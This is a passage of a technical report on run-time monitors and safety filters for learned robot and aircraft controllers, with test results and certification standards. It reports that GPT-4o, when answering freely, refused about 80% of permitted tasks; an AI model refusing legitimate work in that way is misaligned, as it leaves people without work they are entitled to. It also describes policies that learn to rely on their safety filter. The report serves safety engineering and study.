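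Distance limits still work well for preventing contact that the task doesn't require. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that protects the whole arm and treats a held object as an extension of it. In simulation, π0.5 avoided collisions in 91.2% of runs with the filter, up from 23.1% without it, and completed more tasks.

### Monitors that judge meaning

The danger of a robot's movement can depend on what it is holding, such as a knife, and who is nearby. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies on pairs of tasks that require the same movement but differ in meaning, such as pushing something into a harmless slot or into a power socket. They trained four policies on only the safe tasks. As the policies got better at those, they also carried out more of the dangerous ones. A monitor that checks only movement would barely distinguish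 the safe task from the dangerous one.

Several teams have therefore used language models to identify the hazard and a conventional filter to enforce the limit. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, 2024) first build a 3D map of the scene with labelled objects. For each object, they then ask a language model whether the robot may carry its load above or near that object, whether it should slow down, and whether it may tilt the load. If the robot is holding a cup of water, the answers might put a forbidden zone above a laptop. A control barrier function, described earlier, keeps the gripper out of the zone.

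In 40 trajectories on a real arm, this filter allowed no violations. A filter that only prevented collisions broke the rules about 31% of the time when the arm held a knife. But the language model wrote those rules, so the result shows that the filter enforces them without showing that they are right. In a separate test on more than 50 known constraints, the model found 99% of them, but 40% of the constraints it proposed were unnecessary. The team had revised the questions it asked the model until accuracy on that test set was good enough, so results may be worse on new scenes.

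In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model receives the task instruction and a camera image. The model can refuse the task, as it should if told to put a metal cup in a microwave. Otherwise it names pairs of objects and the arrangement to avoid, such as coffee above a laptop. A filter then steers the held object around the forbidden space.

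In simulation, the system completed 81.4% of runs safely, compared with 51.7% for plain obstacle avoidance. Those averages include three harmless tasks in which plain avoidance scored 100%. On the three tasks with a real hazard, the system scored about 66% and plain avoidance about 3%. On a real arm, the system succeeded safely in all five runs with the coffee and four of five with a dripping steak, while plain avoidance did so in one of five with each. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55% at 95% confidence.

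The share of hazards missed depends heavily on the model and on how developers prompt it. GPT-4o missed 7.5% of hazards when it had to answer through a fixed set of functions. When it could answer freely, it missed 25% and refused about 80% of the tasks it should have accepted. GPT-6 missed 3.8% with the functions, at more than four times the cost. Other models did worse with the functions, and Gemini ER 2's misses rose from 13.2% to 41.5%.

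Even a 3.8% miss rate is high for a safety function. If a knife hazard came up ten times an hour, the monitor would miss one about every two and a half hours. The limit for performance level d is one dangerous failure in a million hours.

Recognising that something has already gone wrong seems harder still. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) reports testing eleven vision-language models on 250 pictures in which a robot had disturbed an object it was told to avoid, and 250 in which it had not. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the best overall accuracy but detected only 56.4% of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 85.6% but also flagged 64% of the safe pictures. Two models detected none of the failures. The paper also describes a filter trained to follow written rules such as "avoid the milk box". Using camera images, the filter cut collisions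 in a grasping task from 76% of runs to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%.

Monitoring also takes time, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that the delay while a monitor makes a diagnosis can cause the collision it is meant to prevent. If the packing arm's monitor took one second longer to respond, the worker could walk 1.6 metres and the arm could move 1 metre, so the required separation distance would grow from 1.09 to 3.69 metres. Brunke and colleagues and Sosa Guzmán and colleagues both avoid this delay by querying the model before the arm moves, but the filter has no rule for a laptop that the worker puts on the bench afterwards.

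### From detecting danger to choosing a safe action

Better detection alone would not be enough for coverage, because the arm also needs a safe action to switch to. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested whether a robot's own policy could supply one, by drawing 16 possible movements from the policy and executing the safest. Movements counted as unsafe if they had physical effects such as pushing another object more than 5 millimetres or tilting a carried one too far.

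Bolla trained neural networks to predict which movements were dangerous. A network's score was the chance that it rated a dangerous case as riskier than a safe one, so guessing would score 50%. Across many situations, the networks scored up to 86%. A network that never saw the proposed movement did just as well, which suggests that the networks had learned to recognise dangerous situations rather than dangerous movements. When comparing the 16 movements available in one situation, the networks scored only 55% to 56%.

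Using an exact copy of the simulator to choose actions raised the share of safe runs by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on the main benchmarks. However, it took 5 to 8 seconds whenever the first choice was unsafe, while the robot carries out each decision in a quarter of a second. In one set of tasks, all 64 alternatives were also unsafe in 43% of the cases where the first choice was unsafe. Two simple fallback motions, lifting the gripper and lifting it away from the nearest object, recovered most of the benefit without ranking the policy's proposed actions. This supports F3269's requirement for a separate recovery function, although the same two motions would not help an arm that is holding a patient.

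### A learned monitor and the standard

All these monitors are learned, which is a problem because F3269 lets a monitor count toward coverage only where engineers can show beforehand that it detects misbehaviour. Nobody can yet show that for a vision-language model looking at a cluttered bench. Chen and colleagues tried one as a guard that replaced a policy's action with a hold when it classified the task as unsafe, and found that it had the same blind spots as its underlying model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends using such models as assistants and confirming their outputs with an independent check wherever correctness can be written down. That works for a rule such as "stay out of this zone", because ordinary software can verify that the arm stayed out, but this check doesn't show whether the zone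 was in the right place or whether the model overlooked a knife.

Like learned perception, a learned monitor can still help by adding restrictions. But the packing arm's official coverage would stay at two of the six hazards, and the manufacturer could not rely on the learned monitor when deciding whether to allow knives on the bench.

In a factory, a manufacturer can often do better by replacing recognition of a hazard with a measurement. Each knife could sit in a holder with a certified switch, and the safety controller could let the arm move only when the knife is in its holder or a gate keeps the worker out. The arm would not need to recognise knives, provided that nobody brings in one without such a holder.

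## Neural-network controllers tested behind a monitor

Engineers have flown aircraft controlled by neural networks, with a monitor or a safety pilot ready to take over. Most of the published tests date from 2020 to 2024 and involved few flights. They show how to build a monitor and where it falls short, but they provide little evidence of how reliable it is.

### Steering along a taxiway

Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, worked with Boeing on a neural network that helps an aircraft taxi, in a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the painted centreline, and the steering follows that estimate. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the safeguard around the network, which follows the 2017 edition of F3269. The safeguard must keep the aircraft on the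 pavement without stopping it on the runway more often than necessary.

Three monitors with no learned parts estimate the same distance in different ways.

| Monitor | How it estimates the distance | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Adds up the receiver's velocity readings over time | Normally |
| Vision | Finds the painted line with conventional image processing | When satellite data are missing or less accurate |
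| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When neither of the others is available |

Adding up readings also adds up their errors. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of 4.5 metres after 30 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. The system therefore starts the inertial calculation from the best recent estimate and uses the vision monitor to correct the satellite estimate.

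The guard can slow or stop the aircraft. An aircraft braking at 2 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop from 10 m/s but only about 6 metres from 5 m/s. If its heading is 5 degrees off, it drifts 2.2 metres sideways while stopping from 10 m/s and about half a metre from 5 m/s. Slowing also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' uncertainty to fall. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training images, and its output helps the aircraft return to normal speed. This looks like a weak point, since resemblance to the training images is being used to loosen a safety restriction.

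In a demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, a Collins Aerospace team deliberately trained networks badly to provoke failures. One network trained only on morning images and then had to taxi at 4 p.m. Another trained only on afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. The monitor intervened both times and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer presents these runs as examples and gives no count of missed errors or needless stops. A network that suddenly veered off would also be a harder test than one whose errors came from unfamiliar lighting.

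The monitors calculate the same quantity as the network, so if they were accurate enough to steer by, the aircraft wouldn't need the network. The design makes sense only if the monitors are too coarse for following a line but accurate enough to keep the aircraft on the pavement. Cofer raises a more general version of this concern, asking whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

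### Avoiding another aircraft

The same programme later tested collision avoidance. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a demonstration with a Boeing test aircraft and a second aircraft that acted as the intruder and broadcast its position by radio. A neural network and a backup planner each generated a route around the intruder. The guard predicted the intruder's path and its own aircraft's path under each plan, then selected a plan that kept the required separation.

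Here the recovery manoeuvre is calculated for each encounter, and the guard checks it before relying on it. But the guard checks the network's plan and the recovery against the same prediction of the intruder's path, so if the intruder turned unexpectedly, it would be wrong about both. Cofer's stated goal is to keep the aircraft apart under certain assumptions about how traffic behaves, and the calculation would leave out an intruder that broadcast nothing.

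The team tried different encounter angles, a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network. Again Cofer gives no number of flights or interventions.

Liu, Cofer and Osipychev analysed Boeing's collision-avoidance network on the ground with Marabou, a tool that proves properties of neural networks. They found that the network always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which leaves the least time to react. A few test flights could easily have missed this. The test team can use the tool to choose which encounters to set up, and the guard covers faults that nobody has found yet.

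### Learned agents in a fighter

The best-known flights were in the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 also called VISTA, which the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental control software. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), developers in its Air Combat Evolution programme uploaded their AI agents to the aircraft in December 2022 and flew them several times over a few days.

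Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that earlier agents had beaten human pilots five times out of five in simulators, but that their training had not covered safety rules, including the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. More flights followed in April 2023, and in September 2023 the X-62A fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. It flew defensively at first and attacked only after the team had gained confidence. There were 21 flights in all. Two pilots on board monitored the systems and switched between agents, and they never had to take over the flying. The programme would not disclose how often the agents won.

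The X-62A itself confines experiments to a smaller flight envelope than the F-16's, according to Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*. The envelope's limits, called safety trips, can cover angle of attack, sideslip, load factor, airspeed, roll rate and control-surface movement. If the aircraft crosses one, the system switches off the experimental software and gives the safety pilot control of an aircraft that flies like a normal F-16. In F3269's terms, the trips are the monitor and the pilot is the recovery function.

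Twenty-one flights without a takeover are compatible with a takeover rate of up to 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. They also test the agents more than the guard, because flights in which the recovery never runs cannot show whether it works. Defense News does not report the number of safety trips.

According to Edwards Air Force Base, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds from colliding. Boeing had allowed pilots three seconds to react to an MCAS fault, which proved too short. A safety pilot could prevent a collision in such a pass only by breaking off early, so safety depended largely on the agent and the human pilot in the other aircraft.

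The flights support one of the claims for run-time assurance, that a fixed guard allows quick changes to the system it guards. The base reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during the 21 flights. No developer could put changes through DO-178C at that pace. But the permission was for an experiment over a test range with pilots on board. Breaking Defense reports that James Valpiani, the school's commandant, was concerned that no pathway existed to certify an aircraft under machine-learning control.

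### A filter on the same aircraft

In September 2024, the X-62A flew with a safety filter that corrects commands gradually instead of switching the controller off. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), who describe the filter in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, believe it was the first filter based on control barrier functions to fly on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

The filter has one recovery manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It repeatedly simulates that turn from the aircraft's current state and finds h, the smallest margin to any limit along the way. It then mixes two commands:

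command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × turn's command, where λ = e^(−βh).

If the designer sets β to 1, the pilot has 95% of the authority when h is 3, 63% when h is 1 and none when h is 0. Unlike most filters of this kind, this one does not solve an optimisation problem in each cycle, so it needs less computing time.

A human pilot was in command, not a learned agent. Over five flights he tried to exceed limits on load factor (0.2 to 4 g), altitude (18,700 to 22,700 feet) and position, alone and in combination. Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 test points. In one test, the pilot rolled hard toward a geofence and the filter held the aircraft parallel to it.

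In another test, the aircraft banked to 75 degrees. A level turn at that angle needs 1/cos 75° ≈ 3.9 g, so the filter was using almost all of the allowed load. At 200 m/s, such a turn has a radius of about 1.1 kilometres, so an aircraft heading straight at the fence must start turning at least that far away, plus the distance it covers while rolling.

The flights also exposed weaknesses:

- The measured load factor exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The filter had capped the command, but the aircraft overshot it. If 4 g had been a predefined bound under F3269, this would have counted as a failure of the RTA system. The team suggests adding a margin.
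- The aircraft bounced gently up and down near the altitude limits while the pilot pushed against them. A sharper blend would reduce this, but the team wanted to leave the pilot some control. A designer guarding a neural network has no such reason to hold back.
- Some tests led to rapid losses of speed. The filter's model of the aircraft has no equation for speed and takes the angle of attack to be zero, so the filter could not prevent them.

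Fourteen successes out of 14 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 81%. Singletary also runs 3Laws, a company that turns this kind of research into products. The pilot was still a demanding test because he was trying to break the limits, which most controllers are not designed to do. A neural network could be harder for the monitor to handle in another way, because it can reverse its commands faster than a pilot can move a stick.

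*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports simulations of a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, running behind a filter. The simulations used a model of the X-62A built from flight-test data.

| Work on the X-62A | In command | Guard | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Combat Evolution, 2022–23 | Learned agents | Safety trips and pilots | Flight |
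| Collision and geofence study, 2024 | Learned controller | Filter | Simulation |
| Guardrails, 2024 | Human pilot | Filter | Flight |

None of the flights in this table tested a learned agent behind an automatic filter in a full-size aircraft, which is the case that matters most for certification. The network in the simulation also had an easy task, holding a set altitude, heading and speed.

### Flights since 2025

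*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the assessment of autonomy in fast jets as slow and criticises the fixed observations, actions, tasks and training methods that the X-62A teams had to use. It presents a simulator that researchers can modify more easily. The next step it describes is VENOM, a programme intended to use operational F-16s as test beds and give the agents data from the aircraft's ordinary sensors. A guard on those aircraft would have to use the same imperfect data, so its input manager would matter more than on a heavily instrumented test aircraft.

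Shield AI (2025), a company that sells autonomy software for military aircraft, reports smaller tests of a ground-collision monitor. In June 2025, the monitor flew on a Cessna 170, a light aeroplane, and gave "Pull Up" alerts when it detected simulated terrain ahead. This tested the monitor but not the recovery. In August, the company flew the monitor on a remote-controlled aircraft together with Hivemind, its mission software. These are the company's own accounts, and Hivemind is not necessarily a learned controller.

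### A hazard analysis of a learned wingman

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analyzed the hazards of a hypothetical flight test, Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a human. Their analysis shows how several guards interfere with one another.

| Layer | What it watches | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Desirable behaviour, such as staying out of the lead's jet wash | Rewards the network for it, but enforces nothing |
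| Filter | Distance to the lead and to the edge of the airspace | Corrects the network's command |
| Safety trips | Load, angle of attack, airspeed and similar quantities | Hand control to the safety pilot |
| Safety pilot | Everything he can see | Takes over when he judges it necessary |

The filter has to avoid a collision without crossing a safety trip limit, because that would end the test. If the trip limit is 5 g and the filter may command up to 4.9 g, an overshoot like the one on the X-62A would switch off both the network and the filter in the middle of an avoidance manoeuvre and leave the pilot to finish it. The team asked how wide the gap between the two limits should be but left the answer for later.

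Their method, systems theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts from accidents and hazards, then examines each signal between the parts of the system. The analysts ask how a hazard could arise if a part failed to send the signal, sent it at the wrong moment, or sent it for too long or too short a time. An analysis of component failures alone could miss such cases, because every component may be working.

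The team found a problem with changing the geofence in flight, which the safety pilot or the engineer may need to do as conditions on the range change. If the aircraft is already too close to the new fence, no command can keep it inside, even if the filter works perfectly. The team decided that a new fence should be checked for this before it reaches the filter, with a warning to the crew. A factory that let workers redraw the packing arm's safety zones during a shift would need the same check.

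The analysis also required the filter to send an error signal if it cannot produce a safe output, automatically switching control to the safety pilot. That solution works for the flight test but not for an aircraft without a safety pilot. The team states that its analysis covers only part of what an operational system would need.

### An argument for military airworthiness

The US military judges whether an aircraft is safe to fly by the criteria in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C, many of which assume that engineers can verify the control function directly. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) asked whether a neural network behind a filter could still satisfy the criteria. Earlier work had made a similar case for a switching guard around a simple adaptive controller.

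The safety of an aircraft normally follows from verified properties of its controller and vehicle. Adding a guard means verifying the guard's properties too, but the properties required of the controller and vehicle become simpler. Rowanhill and colleagues wrote out this reasoning as an assurance argument, a tree in which each claim rests on smaller claims and finally on evidence. Its central claim is that every command from the network passes through the guard, a filter that releases only commands that satisfy the safety constraints. This requires correct barrier functions, proof that the filter can satisfy all of them together, and an algorithm that finishes in time.

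In the two sections of the handbook they studied, they identified two criteria that a complex network could not easily meet in the usual way:

- Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazards. The argument meets it only for hazards that the filter's constraints prevent.
- Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying every function. Rowanhill and colleagues see no limitation to their argument here.

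The first criterion again raises the problem of coverage. In Have Leash, the filter would handle collisions and leaving the airspace, but it was not designed to handle loss of control, and its limits on violent manoeuvres apply only to its own corrections. Developers would need other evidence for those hazards, such as the safety trips.

The argument requires 51 pieces of evidence. Most are analysis, and mathematical proofs and equations form the largest group. Others include validated simulations, expert reviews and the authority's sign-off on each safety constraint. The list shows developers how much work remains after the filter is proved correct in theory, since the aircraft model, the wind limits and the computer's timing all need separate evidence.

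Nobody has yet shown that an authority would accept the argument. Rowanhill and colleagues say that experts and regulators must examine it, and they did not have time to analyse other important sections of the handbook, including those on how the control system behaves. Hobbs and Li point out that the main roadmaps for certifying neural networks have concentrated on kinds of learning other than reinforcement learning, such as recognising objects in images. They still think run-time assurance is the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers.

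### Training with the monitor switched on

A reinforcement-learning agent improves by trying actions, including bad ones. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) argues that a scoring system alone often can't prevent unsafe behaviour during learning, and that one exploratory action can put a very fast vehicle into a state it can't recover from. Its method therefore restricts the agent to admissible actions from the start. The argument is strong for a machine that learns on real hardware but weaker for one that learns in a simulator, where a crash does no damage and teaches the agent something.

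Training behind a guard can make the agent depend on it. Suppose the packing arm is moving at 1 m/s, 0.3 metres from a post, and the filter described earlier requires it to brake at 2.3 m/s² or harder.

| Policy's request | What the filter sends to the arm | Size of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | Brake at 2.3 m/s² | 4.3 m/s² |
| Hold speed | Brake at 2.3 m/s² | 2.3 m/s² |
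| Brake at 1 m/s² | Brake at 2.3 m/s² | 1.3 m/s² |

The arm moves the same way and the policy gets the same score in all three cases, so training doesn't favor braking, and the policy may learn to accelerate toward the post every time. It looks perfectly safe behind the filter, but if the filter failed, the arm would hit the post at about 1.5 m/s.

A developer can discourage the policy from depending on the filter by deducting points in proportion to each correction, so that the policy learns to brake on its own. But if the deduction is too large, the policy may avoid any position where the filter acts, including those it needs for packing. Training without the filter avoids dependence, but the finished policy then meets corrections it has never experienced. It might keep pushing against a limit, as the pilot of the X-62A did on purpose.

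Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues suggest ending a training run when a safety trip occurs. The agent then loses the reward it could still have earned, so it can learn to stay away from the limits without having its commands corrected. Their Have Leash plan also included flying one network trained with the filter and another trained without it, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

Developers can easily check whether a policy depends on its guard by running the finished policy in simulation with the guard switched off and counting the violations. The count matters even when the guard is excellent, because a guard that has to act more often will also fail more often.

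### Learned robots behind physical limits

Researchers have tried the same combination on smaller machines. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) combined run-time assurance with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to inspect a spacecraft, and demonstrated the combination on drones. Before the X-62A flights, Singletary and colleagues had tested their blended filter on a quadrotor flown by a human pilot. The filter brought the quadrotor to a stop from more than 100 km/h before it crossed a vertical geofence.

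Singletary and colleagues point to earlier work in which filters kept four-legged and hopping robots safe using drastically simplified models. Such a filter may treat the robot as a point with a speed and a direction, and leave the legs to a separate walking controller. The filter is then simple enough to analyse, but its guarantee depends on how well the robot follows the commanded speed. If the robot keeps moving at 0.2 m/s for one second after a stop command, the filter needs at least 20 centimetres of extra margin. A slippery floor could greatly increase that distance, and a learned walking controller makes it harder to predict.

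On robot arms, the effect of a filter on task success varies widely. The whole-arm filter VLPSA raised task success in simulation, probably because a collision often ruins the task as well, whereas the learned filter that Tabbara and colleagues tested lowered it sharply. The difference may come from how precisely each filter locates the danger, since a less precise filter has to block more actions.

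Success rates do not show how often the filter had to act. Suppose two packing policies each make ten decisions a second and complete 90% of their tasks behind the same filter. If the filter corrects 1% of the first policy's decisions and 40% of the second's, it acts six times a minute for the first and 240 times a minute for the second. Their success rates are the same, but the second policy would be much more dangerous if the filter failed. Zheng and colleagues make the related point that, for learned systems in general, a strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the whole system stays within its limits.

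Trials on real arms are also far too short to show that a guard is reliable. Brunke and colleagues recorded 40 movements without a violation, which is compatible with a violation rate of up to 7%. A robot maker claiming performance level d would have to support the claim by analysing the guard, as an aircraft maker does.

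## How much credit aviation authorities give to a monitor

An aircraft maker who builds a certified monitor around a learned controller hopes to produce less evidence about the controller itself. Authorities have long allowed this when both parts are conventional, but they have allowed very little of it for learned parts. Some of their reasons apply to any monitored function, learned or not.

### Lowering the level of one part

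The rules for this trade are in ARP4754B, SAE's guidelines for developing a whole aircraft. Regulators accept the guidelines as a means of compliance with their system-safety rules, according to The Air Current's glossary of certification terms. The developer works back from each accident to the errors that could cause it. If an error in a single function could cause the accident, that function must meet the full assurance level. If the accident requires errors in two independent functions, the developer may divide the assurance work between them in either of two ways.

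| Worst effect | One function can cause it alone | Independent functions, first option | Independent functions, second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A, the others at C or above | Two at B, the others at C or above |
| Hazardous | B | One at B, the others at D or above | Two at C, the others at D or above |

Suppose a learned controller moves an airliner's elevators and a monitor catches its dangerous commands. Without the monitor, the controller would need to meet level A. Under the first option, the monitor must meet level A and the controller can drop to level C. The second option requires level B for both, which is little help because no authority has an accepted way for a neural network to reach level B.

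F3269 gives the monitor more credit than ARP4754B does, since it sets no assurance level for the complex function. An applicant who follows both documents would still have to bring the controller to level C, where DO-178C's traceability and coverage objectives are an obstacle.

Putting two functions in separate boxes does not make them independent. ARP4754B covers independence in both requirements and development. Suppose the cargo drone's learned controller plans its route on a digital map, and the monitor checks the route against the same map. If the map leaves out a new housing estate, the controller flies over it and the monitor accepts the route. Both work as specified, but their requirements share the same error. Independent development guards against later mistakes, such as a compiler fault that affects both programs. It usually means using different teams, languages or processors,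 as Airbus did with the A320's two types of flight-control computer.

The developer also has to look for causes of failure that the controller and monitor share, such as a common power supply, cooling fan or airspeed probe. If the two run on the same processor, the software that separates their memory and computing time also needs level A, because without that separation a fault in the controller could corrupt the monitor.

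A learned controller has an advantage here because engineers train it on data but write the monitor from equations, so the same mistake is unlikely to end up in both. The two could still share a flaw if engineers trained the controller in a simulator and used that simulator's model of the aircraft to set the monitor's trigger threshold.

### Losing the function still counts

DO-178C has its own rule for monitors. Guarded software may drop to the level that matches the loss of its function, on these conditions:

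- The monitor takes the level of the worst failure it guards against.
- The developer shows that the monitor detects the faults it is meant to detect, under all necessary conditions.
- No single failure can both cause the hazard and disable the monitor.

The rule refers to loss of the function because a guard contains an error by taking the function away. If an airliner's learned controller misbehaves in cruise and the guard switches to a simple autopilot that holds height and heading, the pilots have a little more work, so the loss is probably minor. If the same thing happens 15 metres above the runway in fog, the pilots may be unable to land by eye. The loss could then be catastrophic even though the guard switched perfectly, and the controller would need level A for that reason alone. The developer can avoid this only with a recovery function that can finish the landing or climb away safely.

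### How reliable the guard has to be

The same guard also needs a limit on how often it can fail. Suppose a learned controller needs rescue once in 100 flight hours, and every failed rescue ends in a catastrophe. To stay within one catastrophe in a billion flight hours, the monitor and recovery function together may fail in at most 10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ of rescues, or one in ten million. If the controller needed rescue 100 times less often, the limit would rise to one in 100,000.

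| The controller needs rescue | Rescues that may fail | Rescues to test without a failure, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 hours | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Once in 10,000 hours | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Once in a million hours | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

The F-16's ground collision system made 1,670 test pull-ups without a failure, which is not quite enough for the table's bottom row. Waiting for rescues to happen in normal flying would take as long as testing an unguarded controller. Thirty million rescues at one per 100 hours take three billion hours, and the other two rows give the same total. Engineers therefore have to provoke the rescues, mostly in simulation, and then argue that the provoked rescues resemble real ones.

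The multiplication also assumes that whatever makes the controller fail does not also affect the guard. Suppose one rescue in 1,000 begins with a sensor fault that also causes the monitor to miss the danger. The rate of catastrophes is then at least 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten thousand times the target, however reliable the guard is otherwise. The design would also break the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

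Even with a perfect monitor, a controller can exceed the FAA's failure limits because each rescue interrupts the function it provides. One rescue in 100 hours is a rate of 10⁻² per hour, while the limit is about 10⁻³ for a minor failure and 10⁻⁵ for a major one. If each rescue takes the function away for the rest of the flight, the controller fails ten times too often even when the loss is only minor. The rate would be acceptable if losing the function had no effect on safety, or perhaps if the recovery handed control back quickly enough that the interruption did not matter.

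### Why these rates suit hardware better than software

Engineers can measure the failure rate of hardware and calculate with it. Suppose the monitor's circuit fails once in 100,000 hours on average, and a self-test checks it before each ten-hour flight. The circuit could fail silently at any point in the flight, so the chance that it has failed at a random moment is about 10⁻⁵ × 10 ÷ 2 = 5 × 10⁻⁵. That is 500 times the budget of 10⁻⁷. To meet the budget, the self-test would have to run every 72 seconds.

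The other remedy is to add a second circuit. If the circuits fail independently, the chance that both have failed averages (10⁻⁵ × 10)² ÷ 3, or about 3 × 10⁻⁹, which is well within the budget. If 1% of failures disable both circuits at once, the figure rises to about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is over the budget again. An engineer can do these calculations on paper and then check the assumptions against service records.

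Unlike hardware, the monitor's software has no random failure rate, and running a second copy doesn't make it more reliable. Apart from the effects of timing and sensor noise, the program either always detects the danger in a given situation or always misses it. A claim that it misses one danger in ten million therefore depends on how often the aircraft meets the situations that the program mishandles, which could change with a new route or season.

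The draft standard for machine learning takes the same approach. A presentation of it, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, and the hardware it runs on as something that fails at random. A developer can therefore check whether the guard's hardware meets the required budget of one failure in ten million, but for the guard's software the budget mainly shows how much depends on the guard.

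Learned models complicate this because the requirement for a model is often a rate. A runway detector that is allowed to miss 1% of runways still meets its requirement when it misses that many. SAE International and EUROCAE accept this, and describe machine learning safety in terms of performance thresholds and accepted error. A developer could therefore measure how often a learned controller needs the monitor to intervene and use the result in the table above, if the tests cover the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

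### Has an authority accepted F3269?

Slides by Cofer from 2020 describe the goal of F3269 as a standard good enough for the FAA to agree that monitors built to it are sufficient. The FAA, EASA and other authorities appear to have published no decision accepting F3269 as a means of compliance, for drones or any other aircraft. An authority may still have agreed to its use on a particular project, because the FAA settles novel questions with each applicant in issue papers, which are usually not made public.

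The FAA has accepted ASTM standards for drones in other areas, such as F3586-22, which covers the signal by which a drone broadcasts its identity and position (*Accepted Means of Compliance; Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft*, 2022). That standard was meant to satisfy a specific rule, which the FAA issued in January 2021, whereas F3269 describes an architecture that could be used under many rules. An authority that accepted F3269 in general would still have to judge each aircraft's bounds, monitor and recovery function, which may be one reason for the lack of a decision on it.

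A developer can still propose F3269 in a certification plan, but cannot be sure in advance that the authority will agree. Even if the FAA accepts the architecture, it could also ask for evidence about the learned controller, so the new guidance on machine learning matters as much as what happens to F3269.

### The joint standard for machine learning

SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write the standard, which will be ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The first SAE ballot brought about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's working group page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December.

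The process in the draft replaces tracing through the code with control over the data and the training. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes the main steps. The developer writes requirements for the model and the data processing around it, gathers data that meet set quality criteria, trains the model and verifies it. The developer then shows that the model performs as well on the aircraft's computer, which may handle numbers differently from the machines used for training.

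The first edition will cover only models that developers train on labelled examples and freeze before installation, and only up to level C. It excludes controllers trained by reinforcement learning, like the agents that flew the X-62A. EUROCAE plans to report on the gaps for reinforcement learning by June 2027, and a standard would have to come after that.

Under the draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, a monitor adds to the evidence about the model but does not excuse the developer from the training process. Whether the standard can be used at all might also depend on the monitor. The draft excludes cases where the hazard assessment leads to an item level above C, and this rule can be read in two ways. A hazard assessment grades a function by its worst effect, before anyone has chosen an architecture, which suggests that no function with catastrophic failures would qualify.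 But developers assign item levels afterwards, taking the architecture into account. On the second reading, an elevator controller that a level A monitor had brought down to C would just qualify. The final text needs to settle this, because a learned controller with a monitor is the obvious borderline case.

### EASA's proposals

EASA published its first proposed rules on artificial intelligence, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA wrote them in response to the European Union's AI Act, and they set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. They apply to systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them under human control (Level 2). According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled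 data. Rules for reinforcement learning will come later.

Ryan reports that comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal, planned for 2026, will connect the general standards to the rules for each field. The terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* list the rules on initial airworthiness, drones, air operations and air traffic management among those to amend. Makers of learned flight controllers will have to wait for the second proposal to see exactly what requirements an aircraft must meet.

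EASA has applied its earlier guidance to individual projects through special conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that at first it will accept only machine-learning components that contain no level A or B items and are trained offline by supervised learning. A component also gets no lower level for being part of a larger system. This last rule could mean that EASA refuses the reduction in ARP4754B for anything learned. It could also mean only that a developer may not assign the network a lower level than the component that contains it, which would leave room for a reduction when an independent guard is outside that component. An applicant would need to ask EASA before designing around either reading.

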